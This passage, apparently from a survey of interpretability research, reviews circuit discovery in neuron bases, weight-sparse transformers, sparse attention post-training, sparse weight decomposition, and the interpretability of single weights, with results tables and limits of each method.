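Parekh also names the feature dictionary, the particular transcoder that supplies the features, as a source of uncertainty. The comparison of thresholds can't measure this uncertainty because it starts from a single run with one dictionary. Comparing dictionaries would be harder, because two transcoders may divide the same activations into different features, which would have to be matched before a vote on edges.

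### Plain neurons as units

Neurons belong to the original model, so a circuit made of them needs no replacement model or error nodes. Arora and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement.

"How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?" also found that neuron circuits were much more specific to their task than circuits of whole components, though they varied more from prompt to prompt. Yavuz found that ablating neurons can damage an answer even if those neurons seem to carry no information about the question.

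### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI change the model itself by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with a dense model and gradually reduce the number of weights they keep, usually over the first half of training.

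A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce weights, so training tends to put it in one or a few. The researchers also set most activations to zero, usually keeping the largest quarter at each point in the model.

Most of their models have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 channels wide. The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

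The circuits are much finer than those made of heads and MLP blocks. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single channel that a component reads or writes, and an edge is one nonzero weight. To find a circuit, the researchers learn which nodes to keep:

- A mask switches each node fully on or off on every forward pass, which avoids Edge Pruning's problem with fractional masks.
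- An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.
- Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty for the number of nodes kept.
- A removed node takes its average value over the training data.

They searched until the circuit reached a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They repeated the search 256 times for each model-task pair to tune the search's settings.

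### How much smaller the circuits are

The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The difference was similar across a range of task losses.

Some of this reduction comes from counting each nonzero weight as an edge. Suppose a circuit has 20 channels and 10 neurons that could read from them. In a dense model, every neuron has a nonzero weight for every channel, so the circuit has 200 edges. In a sparse model, the same nodes might have only 15 edges. The sparse circuit is easier to trace, but it has just as many nodes.

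The smallest circuits are simple enough to follow completely. The one for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. These neurons and attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

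Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers found that the full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

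This is stronger evidence than a high score on the prompts used to find the circuit, because the explanation predicted a new failure in the intact model. But the bracket circuit is less isolated than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components omitted from the simplified account add another 1,217.

### How well the circuits pass the tests

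Gao and colleagues tested sufficiency by mean-ablating everything outside a circuit, which preserved its performance on the task. They tested necessity by ablating the circuit inside the full model, which severely damaged performance. The second result is more informative than it would be for a large circuit, because these circuits contain only a tiny fraction of the model's nodes.

Before measuring the loss in the sufficiency test, the researchers rescale and shift the circuit's logits, because pruned circuits are often overconfident or underconfident. This makes the test easier to pass. A circuit that passes may rank the two answers correctly but give them quite different probabilities from the full model. The researchers say it is unclear whether the adjustment is justified in general.

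They also acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with its values on other text, instead of with its average as mean ablation does. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent, such as two different activations that both supposedly mean "this variable is a string". In their early experiments, even the first part of the test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

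However, patching between paired prompts can miss part of a circuit, which is a good reason not to rely on it. In a task about whether a variable holds a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching therefore leaves the name unchanged and misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Replacing activations with their average over ordinary code removes the name, so the circuit has to include the copying part.

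### The cost of sparsity

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little computation. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and that training frontier models this way will be infeasible.

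Within the range tested, larger models gave better results. With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, adding zero weights improved the model's predictions and made its circuits smaller, because training had more possible connections to choose from. But scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits easy to interpret remains an unsolved problem.

They suggest two ways to make the method useful anyway. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for the same patterns in dense models. The other is to train a sparse model to match a large dense one only on an important range of prompts, such as those involving deception or refusal.

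### Linking a sparse circuit to a dense model

A circuit in a sparse model explains that model, but people mostly want to understand the dense models they use, which may do the same task differently. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models with different random seeds do. This suggests some similarity, but it is weak evidence about mechanisms because some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

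Their stronger test uses bridges, small networks that translate between the activations of a dense model and a sparse one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewards accurate translation and requires the combined system to reproduce the dense model's predictions when computation starts in one model and crosses to the other partway through.

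Researchers used a bridge between a sparse model and a four-layer dense model to change which quotation mark the dense model uses to close a string. They found a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, calculated the change that would turn a double mark into a single one, and used the bridge to translate that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They also tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", but the effect was weaker.

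These interventions show that a direction in the dense model corresponds to a concept in the sparse one, but not that the dense model computes or uses the concept through the same connections. To test the circuit itself, researchers would need to translate each step into the dense model and check whether changing an early step there changes the later ones as predicted.

### Making an existing model sparser

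Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with an ordinary trained model and make only its attention sparse. A standard head gives at least a little attention to every earlier token. Their method adds a gate for each pair of tokens, which is either open or closed:

gate(i, j) = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key vectors that determine how much token i attends to token j, and σ converts their product into a probability. The head can use information from token j only if the gate is open. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss below a set limit. If the loss rises above the limit, the procedure puts more weight on accuracy.

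| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Gates left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and the sparse OLMo largely kept its benchmark results. This makes the method far more practical than training from scratch with sparse weights. However, the percentages refer to connections between tokens, not edges between components, and most of the model's weights are still nonzero.

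To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues ranked components by patching each one, then added them in that order until the circuit explained at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed up to 4 times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. These figures are for single-prompt circuits, using whichever ablation method gave each model its smallest circuit.

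The sparse attention also simplified attribution graphs. In an ordinary model, dozens of heads can carry the effect of one feature on another, so it is hard to tell which head is responsible. With most gates closed, far fewer heads contribute to each edge.

The extra training changes the weights, so the simpler circuits belong to a modified model. That model may use different heads from the original even if its loss is the same. Someone who wanted to edit the original model would need to test the circuit there first.

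### Breaking up a dense model's own weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to avoid both the cost of sparse training and the need for a separate model. They take one of the dense model's weight matrices, W, and approximate it as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Column i of A and row i of B together define a new unit, which reads from the few inputs where the column is nonzero and writes to the few outputs where the row is nonzero. Researchers can rank and ablate these units as they would neurons or features. Yan and colleagues choose A and B to match the original matrix's outputs on a sample of text, so that the approximation is most accurate for activations that occur in practice.

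The method imitated the model as well as transcoders and another trained method did, using less than 1% as much data. On tasks such as IOI and Greater-Than, its circuits also generally needed fewer read and write connections to pass the same tests of sufficiency and necessity.

Most of these experiments, including the one on the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, replaced one MLP matrix at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. The resulting circuit shows which parts of that matrix matter for a task, but the unchanged layers can still do much of the computation. GPT-2 small was the only model in which Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once. The small errors in each matrix then added up, and correcting them required further training of the nonzero values, which again produced a modified model.

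### Whether sparse models use one circuit for all templates

If sparsity makes a model use fewer components, it might also make the model handle different wordings of a task in the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this on models released by Gao's team. They wrote 16 templates for closing strings and 16 for predicting what follows "else" or "elif" in Python, and used CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates.

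| Model | Closing strings | "Else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million, with a quarter of activations kept | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the first of the two models with 3.7 million nonzero weights, because they predict code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits overlapped no more than the dense model's on either task. Overlap rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between different tasks. Adding a limit on activations reduced the overlap.

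Wu and colleagues conclude that sparsity doesn't solve template dependence. The overlap figures are limited evidence for this, because every circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges, whether or not it needed that many. The circuits were so faithful, with an average unfaithfulness of at most 0.03, that they may have included many unnecessary edges that differed between circuits by chance. They also overlapped far more than random circuits of that size, which have an expected overlap index of about 0.03.

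The nine-edge circuit for strings suggests the opposite. It solved Gao's version of the task almost perfectly, so one small circuit was enough, at least in that model and on those prompts. A clearer test would be to find the smallest circuit for each template and run it on the others, as Rai and colleagues did with dense models.

### Reading single weights

All these circuits start with a task that someone has chosen. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask instead whether a person could understand one weight at a time, over all the text a model handles. For each weight they sampled from the MLP layers, they did the following:

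1. Set the weight to zero and record which predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Then restore it only where the rule does not apply.
4. Keep the best rule and test it on new text.

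A good rule repairs most of the damage when the weight is restored only where the rule applies, and little when it is restored everywhere else. Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.002 too high, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect.

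| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two models trained on simple stories give the best comparison because they have the same architecture and differ in sparsity. Even there, nine out of ten nonzero weights in the sparse model had no short rule that worked reliably. The results were better for weights with a large effect on the model's predictions. In the sparse models, about a quarter of these had such a rule.

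This kind of rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes or which other weights it works with. Someone would still have to combine many such weights to explain a behaviour, and in the dense models almost no weights have a reliable rule.
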